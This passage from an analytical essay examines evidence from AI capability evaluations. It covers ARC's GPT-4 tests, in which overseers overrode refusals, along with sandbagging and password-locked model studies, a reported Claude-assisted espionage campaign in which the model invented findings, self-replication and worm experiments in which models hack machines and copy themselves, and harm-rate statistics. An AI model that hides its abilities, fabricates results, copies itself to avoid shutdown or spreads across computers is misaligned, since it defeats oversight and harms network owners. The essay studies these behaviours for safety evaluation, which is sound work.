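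Under the new rules, human overseers could not give an agent any content that might help with the task, such as a possible next step. The TaskRabbit hint would have broken this rule. Overseers could intervene mainly to simulate an action that would have affected the outside world, correct faults in the testers' own software, or override a refusal. When an agent wrote "I cannot complete this task", for example, an overseer might change this to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. Across all 48 runs, an overseer intervened for another reason only once, to close a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA.

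The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four found the password, two made a phone call by writing code, two found a fact on Wikipedia and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks. In the fake-email task, one GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page and then got stuck clicking the wrong thing on a web host's site. It did this "with almost no human intervention", so its mistakes are better evidence about GPT-4 than the TaskRabbit run is.

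Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to copy themselves and survive in the real world. They limited this conclusion to the agents they tested, because better scaffolds or further training might produce much stronger agents from the same models.

### Taking the help away

The obvious way to test whether a success depended on help is to remove the help and rerun the task many times with everything else unchanged. If a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs with a hint and 57 of 100 without it, the hint made little difference, and the success can be credited to the model. If it succeeds in only 2 of 100 runs without the hint, the success depended on both the model and the hint.

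Even then, the hint may not be the main reason for the success. A tester can check this by giving the same hint to a weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds about 60 times, almost any model could have done the task with that much help.

The testers could have tested whether the researcher's hint mattered in the TaskRabbit run by going back to the moment before the researcher stepped in and continuing from there many times, with GPT-4's own sentence in half of the runs and the researcher's in the other half. With only one run, we can't know whether GPT-4 would have asked a copy of itself, failed, and then thought of the worker, or got stuck in a loop, as several of the agents did in the later study.

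The prompt had also suggested using a human. If either suggestion was enough by itself, removing just one would change nothing, and a tester who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester also has to try removing both at once.

OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-4o, on similar tasks, some of them in simplified versions that offered hints or covered only one part. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model completed some steps but scored 0% on the replication tasks in 100 trials. A model that fails with a hint would probably also have failed without one, so this result is better evidence of inability than 100 unaided failures would be.

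Removing a tool without replacing it is often pointless. A model that only produces text can't log in to a website without a browser, however capable it is. A better test, used in the later study, replaces the researcher who did the browsing with software that does the same job and rejects unclear commands. If the model still succeeds, the researcher was only doing what an ordinary program could do.

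A tool may also do the hard part of the task. One of the 12 tasks was to count the dogs in a picture, which these agents could not see. The testers expected a successful agent to find image-recognition software or pay a person to do it. None did. Success would have shown that the agent could get the dogs counted, but it would not have shown whether the model could recognise a dog.

The people who build a scaffold may put part of the solution into it. Kinniment and colleagues developed theirs while trying out tasks that overlapped with the final 12. They mostly fixed bugs and added general advice, such as telling the model that a certain command did not work on web addresses. But they had improved their browsing software on the task of listing BBC articles, and they marked that result to show this. They say that the tasks used to develop a scaffold would ideally be separate from those used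 to test the agent. If an agent succeeds at tasks its builders never saw, the solution can't have been in the scaffold, so we can credit the model, as long as we add that it needs a scaffold of that general kind.

Human labour is harder to classify because a model may be able to buy it. The worker's skill at CAPTCHAs was for sale, and so were the services of 2Captcha. A model with $250 and an account can pay someone to see pictures for it, so its own inability to see them doesn't protect people for long. This is why ARC tested whether GPT-4 could hire people. For the question ARC was asking, the worker's help was therefore a legitimate part of the test. The researcher's hint was not, because a model copying itself across the internet would have no researcher watching over it to delete its bad ideas and write in better ones.

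### Does training reveal an ability or teach one?

Further training is another kind of help, and it changes the model itself. If a model fails at a task, then succeeds after more training, it may have had the ability all along or learned it from that training. ARC could not train GPT-4, and OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to do so before anyone could judge the model's risks reliably.

The type of training does not determine whether a model gains new behaviour or only shows existing behaviour more often. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training a model to imitate examples can give it new behaviour if the examples are good enough. Training by reward, which people often associate with discovery, may only make existing behaviour more frequent if the method keeps the model close to where it started.

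Researchers have therefore turned to models whose abilities they know in advance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Their performance with the password showed that they still had the ability. The study then tried to recover it by training the models without the password. On tasks that required a long answer, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds. A model is unlikely to learn a whole skill from a single example, so the training seems to have revealed an ability the model already had.

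In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, one team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that was hiding abilities. But it also raised the scores of some honest models, one of them by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. Even when the second team could train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly.

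Oak, one of the password-locked models, scored about 35 points higher on a set of hacking puzzles after training, but only 13 points higher when given the password. The lock can't explain the other 22 points. Either the demonstration taught Oak something, or it brought out ability that Oak did not normally show even with the password.

In noughts and crosses, seeing one winning game clearly taught several models, including honest ones, and they reached nearly 100%. Their opponent always replied in the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves. Cedar, another model that was hiding its ability, also reached 100% after training on a science question. That question contained no moves to copy, so the training must have removed whatever was holding Cedar back.

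If nothing in the training could teach the skill, any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested an extreme case of this idea by adding random noise to models' internal numbers. Random noise can't teach a model anything, but it raised the scores of models that had been instructed to underperform. However, when Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on their locked models, the gains were small and inconsistent, and unlocked models often improved too.

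The most convincing evidence so far comes from *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gave models short pieces of code and asked them to find the security flaw in each. On the hard pieces, a strong model found 71.2% of the flaws and a weak one 7.8%. A password-locked version of the strong model found 0.7% without its password. After the locked model was trained very briefly on the weak model's answers to other hard pieces, its score rose to 61.4%.

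This could hardly have come from the weak model, because it got most of the answers wrong. The training helped only models that were performing below their ability, and it cut the original strong model's score from 71.2% to 23.5%.

A large gain from poor teaching is therefore strong evidence that the ability was already there, but the absence of a gain is much weaker evidence that it was missing. In the same experiment, Finke and colleagues built a new model that hid its findings and trained it to resist attempts to bring them out. The brief training that had brought the locked model to 61.4% brought this one to only 7.8%. In its private reasoning, though, it still identified the hard flaws about as often as the original model did, so it had kept the skill. Training on unrelated conversations had little effect for hundreds of steps, then restored 40% of the hard answers at 512 steps, and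 after that began to ruin the model.

A tester who had stopped at 64 steps would have seen a score of 3.3% and might have concluded that the model could not find such flaws. Two months earlier, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) had stated that training "already elicits hidden capability" when testers have full access to a model. This claim now seems true only of models that nobody has prepared to resist such training. However, Finke and colleagues knew in advance most of the methods their model would face, and they warn that stronger methods might still work.

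All these experiments begin with a complete skill that someone has hidden, but an ordinary model may have only part of a skill. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model trained to match medical terms with their code numbers learned the pairs more accurately where it had already shown some trace of the right answer. In such a case, training partly reveals the skill and partly teaches it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to define the distinction between revealing and teaching mathematically, but testers don't yet have a standard measure.

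Evaluators can ask how much the training data could have taught the model, and whether the same training also helps a model known to lack the skill. If a few poor or unrelated examples are enough for the model to succeed, the original model already had the ability. If success takes thousands of expert demonstrations, we should attribute the ability to the trained model and say only that the original could be trained to succeed.

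### When the help comes from an attacker

Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't care how credit for a success is divided between the model and its human helpers. An attacker will supply accounts, money, software and hints, and would have given GPT-4 the researcher's hint in a few seconds. If misuse depends only on what people can get out of a model, as Barnett and Thiergart hold, a success with help may be a good counterexample to the claim that people can't get much out of it.

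Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of this kind. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

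According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and deciding which data to take. Anthropic also reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

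PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism from security critics. Anthropic published none of the usual technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so outsiders can't check the account as Popper's doubters could go and look at the white ravens. The company also profits from a reputation for powerful models, though it has little to gain from reporting that criminals used one of them or that the model made things up.

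It is also unclear what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of. Anthropic says it based the figure on the volume and speed of requests and on patterns of activity. In one of the two examples it gives with times, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between 1% and 14%, but they leave out the work of choosing targets and building the software that directed Claude.

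No such percentage can measure how much the human help mattered. A person who spends two minutes approving a plan may add nothing, if they always say yes, or may prevent a mistake that would have ruined the operation. To find out, someone would have to run the same operation in a safe test environment without the approvals and the checking. The approvals probably matter less than the checking. A program that always answered yes could replace the approvals, but without checking, an agent that acts on passwords it has invented will soon get stuck.

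The opposite check, removing Claude and keeping the people, matters more for judging the danger. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and such a group might have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, though perhaps more slowly or with more staff. The campaign refutes the claim that nobody could use Claude to do most of the work of a real intrusion, but it doesn't show how many of the intrusions would have failed without Claude.

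Anthropic also suggests that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because skilled people chose the targets, built the software around Claude and caught its false reports. An amateur could copy the software but might not recognise an invented result. Testing the suggestion would require comparing amateurs who use the model with amateurs who don't.

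## Self-replication in the laboratory: success at part of a task

In 2023, ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself without human help and concluded that it could not do so effectively. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models anyone can download had done so, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The "red line" refers to international statements on AI safety, one of which holds that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

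### The Fudan experiments

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with about 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Pan and colleagues put each model in a scaffold and told it to create a running copy of itself on the same computer. They ran ten trials per model and reset the computer after each one. Llama succeeded in five trials and Qwen in nine.

A copy counted only if it was running, could do everything the original could, and would carry on if the original stopped. So besides copying the files, the system had to start two programs, one for the model and one for the scaffold. In three trials Llama never found a way to do this, and it sometimes started a dummy program and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed trial, a system identified its own model as possibly interfering with the copy and shut it down, which ended the attempt.

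Nobody helped the systems during the trials, so these successes are clearer evidence of what a system can do alone than GPT-4's success with the TaskRabbit worker. But the researchers had prepared the computer well. Each system's starting folder contained its weights and the code of its scaffold, and the computer had eight A100s, powerful data-centre processors, enough to run two complete systems at once. A system never had to steal its own weights, break into anything, pay for a computer or hide from anyone. Pan and colleagues had earlier seen a system copy itself between two computers on a local network, and they moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

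In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them copied themselves at least once. (A few passages give the number as nine, but the abstract and results give 11.) The highest success rate for any system was 70%. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its trials.

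The copy now had to run in a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a second computer. The system had to log in to a service to get the container, notice that some software was missing, and install it. But the task description contained the address and the login details, and the container came with a suitable processor. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the computing resources, which they did because they regard obtaining resources and self-replication as separate abilities. The Qwen model that had succeeded nine times in the first study succeeded at most seven times in the second. The extra steps may have caused the drop, though ten trials are too few to be sure.

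The follow-up also describes a system that copied itself "without explicit instructions" after reading that an upgrade would shut it down. The prompt did not mention copying, but the assigned task was to keep the system running during the upgrade. The run is therefore weak evidence that a model would try to survive when nobody had asked it to.

The Fudan experiments do refute the claim that no freely available model can make a running copy of itself, on a computer it already has access to, without step-by-step instructions. One success would have been enough to refute it. Pan and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to OpenAI and Google, which had rated the risk from their own models as low. But OpenAI's highest risk level covered models that could, among other things, support themselves financially and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction. The experiments,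 which used a prepared computer in a laboratory, did not test for those abilities.

### RepliBench: testing the parts

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, divides replication into components and tests them separately. A model that wanted to spread across the internet would need four abilities:

- Obtaining weights: it must get its own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
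- Obtaining resources: it must acquire money or computers.
- Replicating onto new computers: it must install and start a working copy there.
- Persistence: it must keep its access to those computers and avoid coming back under human control.

The Institute built 20 families of tasks from these components and tried them on seven leading models. The models were good at using well-defined services, for example to rent a suitable computer or make a payment in cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated bank-style identity check, which required them to forge a photograph and a matching identity card. They also struggled to set up copies that would last and to get weights past realistic security.

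The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. The score is "pass@10", the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time will score about 50%, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 0.5. A model that scores just above 50% can therefore sometimes do a task, but may still fail at more than nine attempts in ten.

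The Institute concluded that the models could not yet perform all the components of self-replication. It reasoned by *modus tollens* that a model that can't perform every component probably can't replicate, but it did not claim that a model able to perform them all could do so.

This argument for inability has two weak points. "The model cannot forge an identity card" is itself a universal claim about all conditions, but the testers have seen the model fail under only some of them. The Institute expected better image generators to improve the scores on that task considerably. The argument also assumes that nobody has overlooked another route. A model that can break into somebody else's computer doesn't have to buy one, so it doesn't need a bank account or have to pass an identity check.

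The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models improved quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still weakest at the later stages, which involve starting copies and keeping them running. The report describes them as "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where a system would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing.

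### Why both findings can be true

The Fudan systems succeeded mainly at one of the Institute's four components, starting a copy on another computer. The leading models in RepliBench were much stronger and found this component hard, but their task was different. They had to build lasting installations from scratch, while the Fudan systems had a working example of themselves to copy, including the scripts that start the model.

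Even a model that was good at every component might rarely complete the whole. Suppose replication takes five steps: getting the weights out, finding money, obtaining a computer, starting the copy and keeping it running. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all five with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or about one attempt in three. To complete the whole chain 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step nearly 96% of the time. At 6.7% per step, the single-attempt rate that yields a pass@10 score of 50%, it would complete the chain about once in 740,000 attempts.

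Independence is a strong assumption. Imagine 100 runs of a five-step chain in which we can check every step, and each step succeeds in 80 runs. If every step succeeds in the same 80 runs, the model completes the chain 80% of the time. But if each step fails in a different 20 runs, every run contains a failure and the model never completes the chain. So a model that scores 80% on each of the five steps could have a success rate on the whole chain anywhere from zero to 80%.

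The true figure may be higher than 33% because the same weakness can make several steps easier. A badly protected computer, for example, may be easy both to get into and to stay on. Agents can also retry failed steps. If a second try is as likely to work as the first, each step's success rate rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 82%. Retrying won't help if the agent fails because it doesn't know how to do the step.

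The figure may also be lower, because testers normally prepare a clean starting state for each component. In a real chain, each step starts from whatever the previous one left behind, including mistakes that did no harm at the time. A long run can also fill up the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, and a clumsy break-in may alert somebody who then removes the copy.

The correct calculation multiplies the success rate at each step among the runs that reached it, and finding those rates requires running the whole chain. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* for the part of the chain from breaking into a computer to producing a working copy. They told each model to break into a target, copy a language model onto it and start the copy. The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs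 in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the model | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open model) | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Opus 4 broke into the target every time, so it would have scored 100% on a test of that step alone. But it produced a working copy in only 6% of runs, mostly because it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but then failed at the last stage. Opus 4.6 had no serious weakness at any stage and succeeded in 81% of runs. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside expert said the trajectory was the "genuinely new" part.

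However, Air and colleagues had the Claude models install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers. The 81% is therefore not a rate of self-replication under the Fudan definition, which requires the copy to do everything the original can. Qwen3.6-27B, on a single A100, did copy itself in 33% of runs.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, also scored 33%, but that figure excludes the 46 of its 82 runs in which it refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowers the score to 15%. Harding and Sharadin would exclude them because a refusal is not an attempt. That is right for judging what the model can do, but the lower figure is more useful for estimating how often an unmodified model will do it on request.

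A copy that can't make further copies is much less worrying, so Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could replicate. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, its copy in 9% against a second, and the copy's copy in 6% against a third. The later targets had different flaws, so the copies were not necessarily worse than the original. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. If the three jumps were independent and each had the 33% success rate of the main tests, such a chain would succeed about once in 27 attempts. One completed chain proves that this kind of spread is possible, but we can infer little from it about how often an attempt would succeed.

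### Three kinds of validity

A replication test can go wrong in several ways that psychologists and other test designers have named. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) uses three of these names in a review of 19 studies.

The Fudan studies required a running copy that answered a message. This gives them better construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure, than a test that gave marks for a convincing plan to replicate, because a model can write a plan it can't carry out.

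Content validity concerns whether a test covers every part of an ability. The Fudan studies leave out getting money and staying hidden. RepliBench covers more of the parts but does not test whether a model can combine them.

External validity concerns whether the result would hold elsewhere, particularly in the real world. A model that copies itself onto an undefended container may fail against a company's network.

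Three of the reviewers scored each study as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient on all three kinds of validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They scored both the second Fudan study and the RepliBench paper as reasonable on construct validity and needing caution on the other two. Because the Fudan study pointed towards the ability and RepliBench pointed against it, Uuk and colleagues rated the Fudan study as "weakly plausible" evidence and RepliBench as "weakly implausible" evidence. Under their rules, this conflict gave autonomous replication an overall rating of "speculative".

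This verdict seems to understate what the two studies found, because it treats them as opposing answers to one question. The Fudan study supports the claim that some models can copy themselves onto a prepared machine, while RepliBench is evidence against the claim that models can manage the whole process unaided. Both findings can be right, and Uuk and colleagues themselves call the studies complementary. Readers also can't tell from the label why a subject received it, because the reviewers use "speculative" both for very low-quality evidence and for decent evidence that conflicts.

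Across eight properties that might contribute to humans losing control of AI, they find loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study earned a good score for external validity, and they suspect that no study of the most dangerous abilities could responsibly do so. The most realistic test of replication, for example, would be to release a self-copying system on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it. We can therefore infer very little from the absence of such evidence about whether a model would succeed.

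Uuk and colleagues also warn that their evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so their review, which appeared in October 2026, did not rate the experiments by Air and colleagues or any other replication result from 2026.

### Replication at the end of 2026

Two other experiments from 2026 went further, in different ways. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) directed by an open language model. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common security flaws. After seven days without human help, it had spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. It also read published security warnings and used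 them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives stage-by-stage figures that seem to come from this experiment. The agent found flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, giving a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack. The worm still reached well over half of the machines, probably in part because it had a week to try different approaches. Clark notes that ready-made tools helped with the copying stage, so the 88% measures the model and its scaffold together.

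Many of the worm's copies would not have counted as self-replication in the Shanghai experiment. Small devices on the network could not run a language model, so the copies there sent their questions to a model on a stronger machine that the worm had already taken over. Without those stronger machines, these copies would have had no model to direct them. The distinction matters little to a network's owner, because the attacker still controls the device. It matters more for the claim that a model can fully reproduce itself, and the counts above do not separate the two kinds of copy.

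In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe the other experiment, which tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. They found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the task from start to finish. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would reach the same level by the end of 2026.

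The tests were considerably simplified. They left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments do not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection is fair as applied to the term "self-replication" but less fair as applied to the warning, which Zhou and Freeman based on a forecast.

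The researchers divided a model among 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, to show that cheap devices could run one at all. It produced less than half a token per second, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. A model spreading this way would probably need a day or more for each copy. Even if it hijacked two million devices, as the real criminal network Kimwolf did, it would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre processors. Internet providers might also spot it, because each copy would require moving very large files between household devices that don't usually communicate with each other.

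By the end of 2026, an open model that runs on one data-centre processor can break into a deliberately vulnerable computer, install itself there and start a copy that does the same to the next one, with no human help after the first instruction. Anyone who still says AI models can't replicate themselves has to mean something narrower, such as that they can't do it against well-defended computers, or can't survive long once people try to remove them.

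Those narrower claims have not been refuted, mainly because these experiments hardly tested them. Air and colleagues built targets that each had one easily exploited flaw and none of a company's usual defences, and the prompt named the target. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable computers powerful enough to run the model. Guan and colleagues chose not to give their worm any means of hiding. A more demanding test would use a closed network with ordinary defences and a team trying to remove the copies, and would count how many remained after a week.

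## One harmful output in 520 prompts: success as a matter of degree

The replication experiments produced high success rates, such as 33% for one model and 81% for another, but tests for harmful behaviour often produce rates close to zero. Suppose a model complies with only one of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. That one answer refutes the claim that the model never complies with such requests. However, most claims about a model concern how often it does something, and, as Popper recognised, no finite run of results can strictly contradict a claimed rate between zero and one.

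### The rates that fit the result

The observed rate is 1/520, or about 0.19%, but the true rate, p, may be higher or lower. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, a tester can calculate an exact 95% interval for p, which excludes the rates that would make the result too surprising. Over many experiments, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

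The lower end is the rate at which one or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. The probability of no successes is (1 − p)^520, so

1 − (1 − p)^520 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.975^(1/520) ≈ 0.00005, or 0.005%

The upper end is the rate at which one success or none would have a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − p)^520 + 520p(1 − p)^519 = 0.025

Solving this equation numerically gives p of about 0.0107, or 1.07%. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from one harmful output in about 20,000 requests to one in about 94.

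Now take the claim that the rate is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the probabilities would be:

- no harmful outputs: 0.99^520 ≈ 0.0054
- exactly one: 520 × 0.01 × 0.99^519 ≈ 0.0282
- one or none: 0.0054 + 0.0282 = 0.0336

If the true rate were 1%, 520 prompts would produce one or no harmful outputs only about 3.4% of the time, and even less often if the rate were higher. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that the rate is below 1%, and is fairly good evidence for it. The 95% interval extends to 1.07% because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A tester who only wants to know whether the rate is low can allow the whole 5% at the upper end, which lowers the upper bound to 0.91%.

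If the model had refused all 520 requests, the same method would have given an upper bound of 0.57%. The single harmful output refutes "never", but it raises the upper bound only to 0.91%.

### When a harmful output favours the safer hypothesis

A tester can also ask which of two harm rates the result favours. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to compare a clean result (no harmful outputs) with a single failure. In her main examples, the riskier hypothesis has twice the harm rate of the safer one, because the most common claim in safety reports is that a rate was halved.

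Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts, we should expect 5.2 harmful outputs at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower. The probability of getting exactly one is 2.8% at the higher rate and 19.3% at the lower. The likelihood ratio is 0.028/0.193, or about 0.15, so this result favours the lower rate by almost seven to one. A tester who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 13%.

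If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the riskier hypothesis. The expected number of harmful outputs is then 0.52 or 0.26, so one harmful output is more than either hypothesis predicts. The likelihood ratio is 1.54, and the tester's probability for the riskier hypothesis rises from 50% to 61%.

The formula explains the reversal. If p is the higher rate, the likelihood ratio for one harmful output is

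2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^519

The 2 comes from the harmful output, which is twice as probable under the riskier hypothesis. The rest comes from the 519 refusals, each of which is slightly less probable under that hypothesis. When p is high enough, the refusals together outweigh the harmful output. The two balance when p is about 0.27%. Exactly one harmful output then has a probability of about 35% under both hypotheses, so getting that result is not evidence for either.

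For a clean result, the 2 disappears and the exponent becomes 520. A clean result always favours the safer hypothesis. Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.133%, which she calls the crossing rate. The table gives her figures in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of two in either direction and two bits is a ratio of four.

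| Riskier rate (the safer rate is half of it) | Clean result, bits | One harmful output, bits | The harmful output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 | 2.77 | the safer hypothesis |
| 0.5% | 1.88 | 0.88 | the safer hypothesis |
| 0.1% | 0.38 | 0.63 | the riskier hypothesis |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 0.96 | the riskier hypothesis |
| 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.996 | the riskier hypothesis |

Kaur correctly describes the clean result as the stronger evidence above the crossing rate, but the two results support opposite conclusions only when p is below 0.27%. Above that, both favour the safer hypothesis, and the clean result favours it more.

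The lower rows of the table matter most for rare, catastrophic harms. At those rates, a clean result on 520 prompts is almost no evidence of safety, and a larger test set strengthens the evidence only in proportion to its size. Shifting the odds tenfold towards safety takes a clean result on 458 prompts if the riskier rate is 1%, but on 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. If the riskier rate is below about 0.0014%, even a clean result on all of them would not halve the odds. She does not claim that help with biological weapons, for example, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

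### Incapable under any elicitation

These comparisons all involve two rates above zero. Kaur separately considers the hypothesis that a model cannot produce a certain output under any elicitation. This is a universal claim, so the asymmetry between success and failure applies again.

Let ε be the probability that a test would report a reproduced harmful output from a model incapable of it, perhaps because of a grader's mistake. If the model is capable and the test finds the output, the likelihood ratio is 1/ε. With ε at 1%, the finding is 100 times more probable if the model is capable. As ε approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and the result comes closer to logically refuting the claim that the model is incapable. A clean result has a ratio of about one however many prompts the tester used, because a capable model that very rarely produces the output would probably have produced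 none either.

The figure 1/ε assumes that the test would certainly find the output if the model were capable. If it would find it only 40% of the time, the ratio is 0.4/ε. When ε is 1%, that is 40, which is still strong evidence. But ε has to be the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the test. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will raise at least one false alarm in 41% of tests with 520 prompts, so reproducing the output matters.

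Kaur warns against combining the two analyses. With ε at 1%, a reproduced success provides 6.6 bits, about eighteen times the 0.38 bits that a clean result provides when the riskier rate is 0.1%. But the 6.6 bits concern whether the model can ever produce the output, while the 0.38 bits concern which of two rates is correct, so comparing them directly greatly exaggerates how much more informative a success is.

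A clean result can also provide much more than one bit of evidence if the search is good. Kaur imagines an expert whose campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 favours the safer hypothesis by nine to one. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a rate of 0.1%. But if the expert would also succeed against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than the one failed campaign in the original example.

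To use this method, testers need to know how often the campaign succeeds against a model that has the ability. They can measure this by running the campaign on such a model, as Finke and colleagues could with their password-locked models. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report the success rate. That rate may also overstate how often the campaign would succeed against a model that recognises tests and fails on purpose. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the last reply, they count as one campaign because they aren't independent trials.

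### Testing whether a rate is below a threshold

To release a model, developers usually need to show that it does something dangerous less often than some threshold, not that it never does. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold, assumes the true rate is at least that high, and rejects the assumption if the number of successes is improbably low.

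With a 1% threshold and a 5% chance of error, the test needs the following numbers of attempts:

| Successes observed | Attempts needed to conclude that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

One success in 520 attempts is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. Two would not be enough, because a rate of exactly 1% would produce two or fewer successes 10.8% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need 2,995 attempts with no successes, so 520 attempts would be too few whatever the result.

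The tester has to fix the number of attempts in advance. A tester who plans 299 attempts, gets one success, and then decides to continue to 473 gives the model two chances to pass. If the model's true success rate is 1%, the chance that the tester wrongly concludes that the rate is lower rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore also offer a sequential test, which lets the tester check the results after every attempt. Using a method invented by the statistician Abraham Wald, the tester updates a likelihood ratio between two rates each time and stops when the ratio passes one of two limits. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are about 19 and 1/19.

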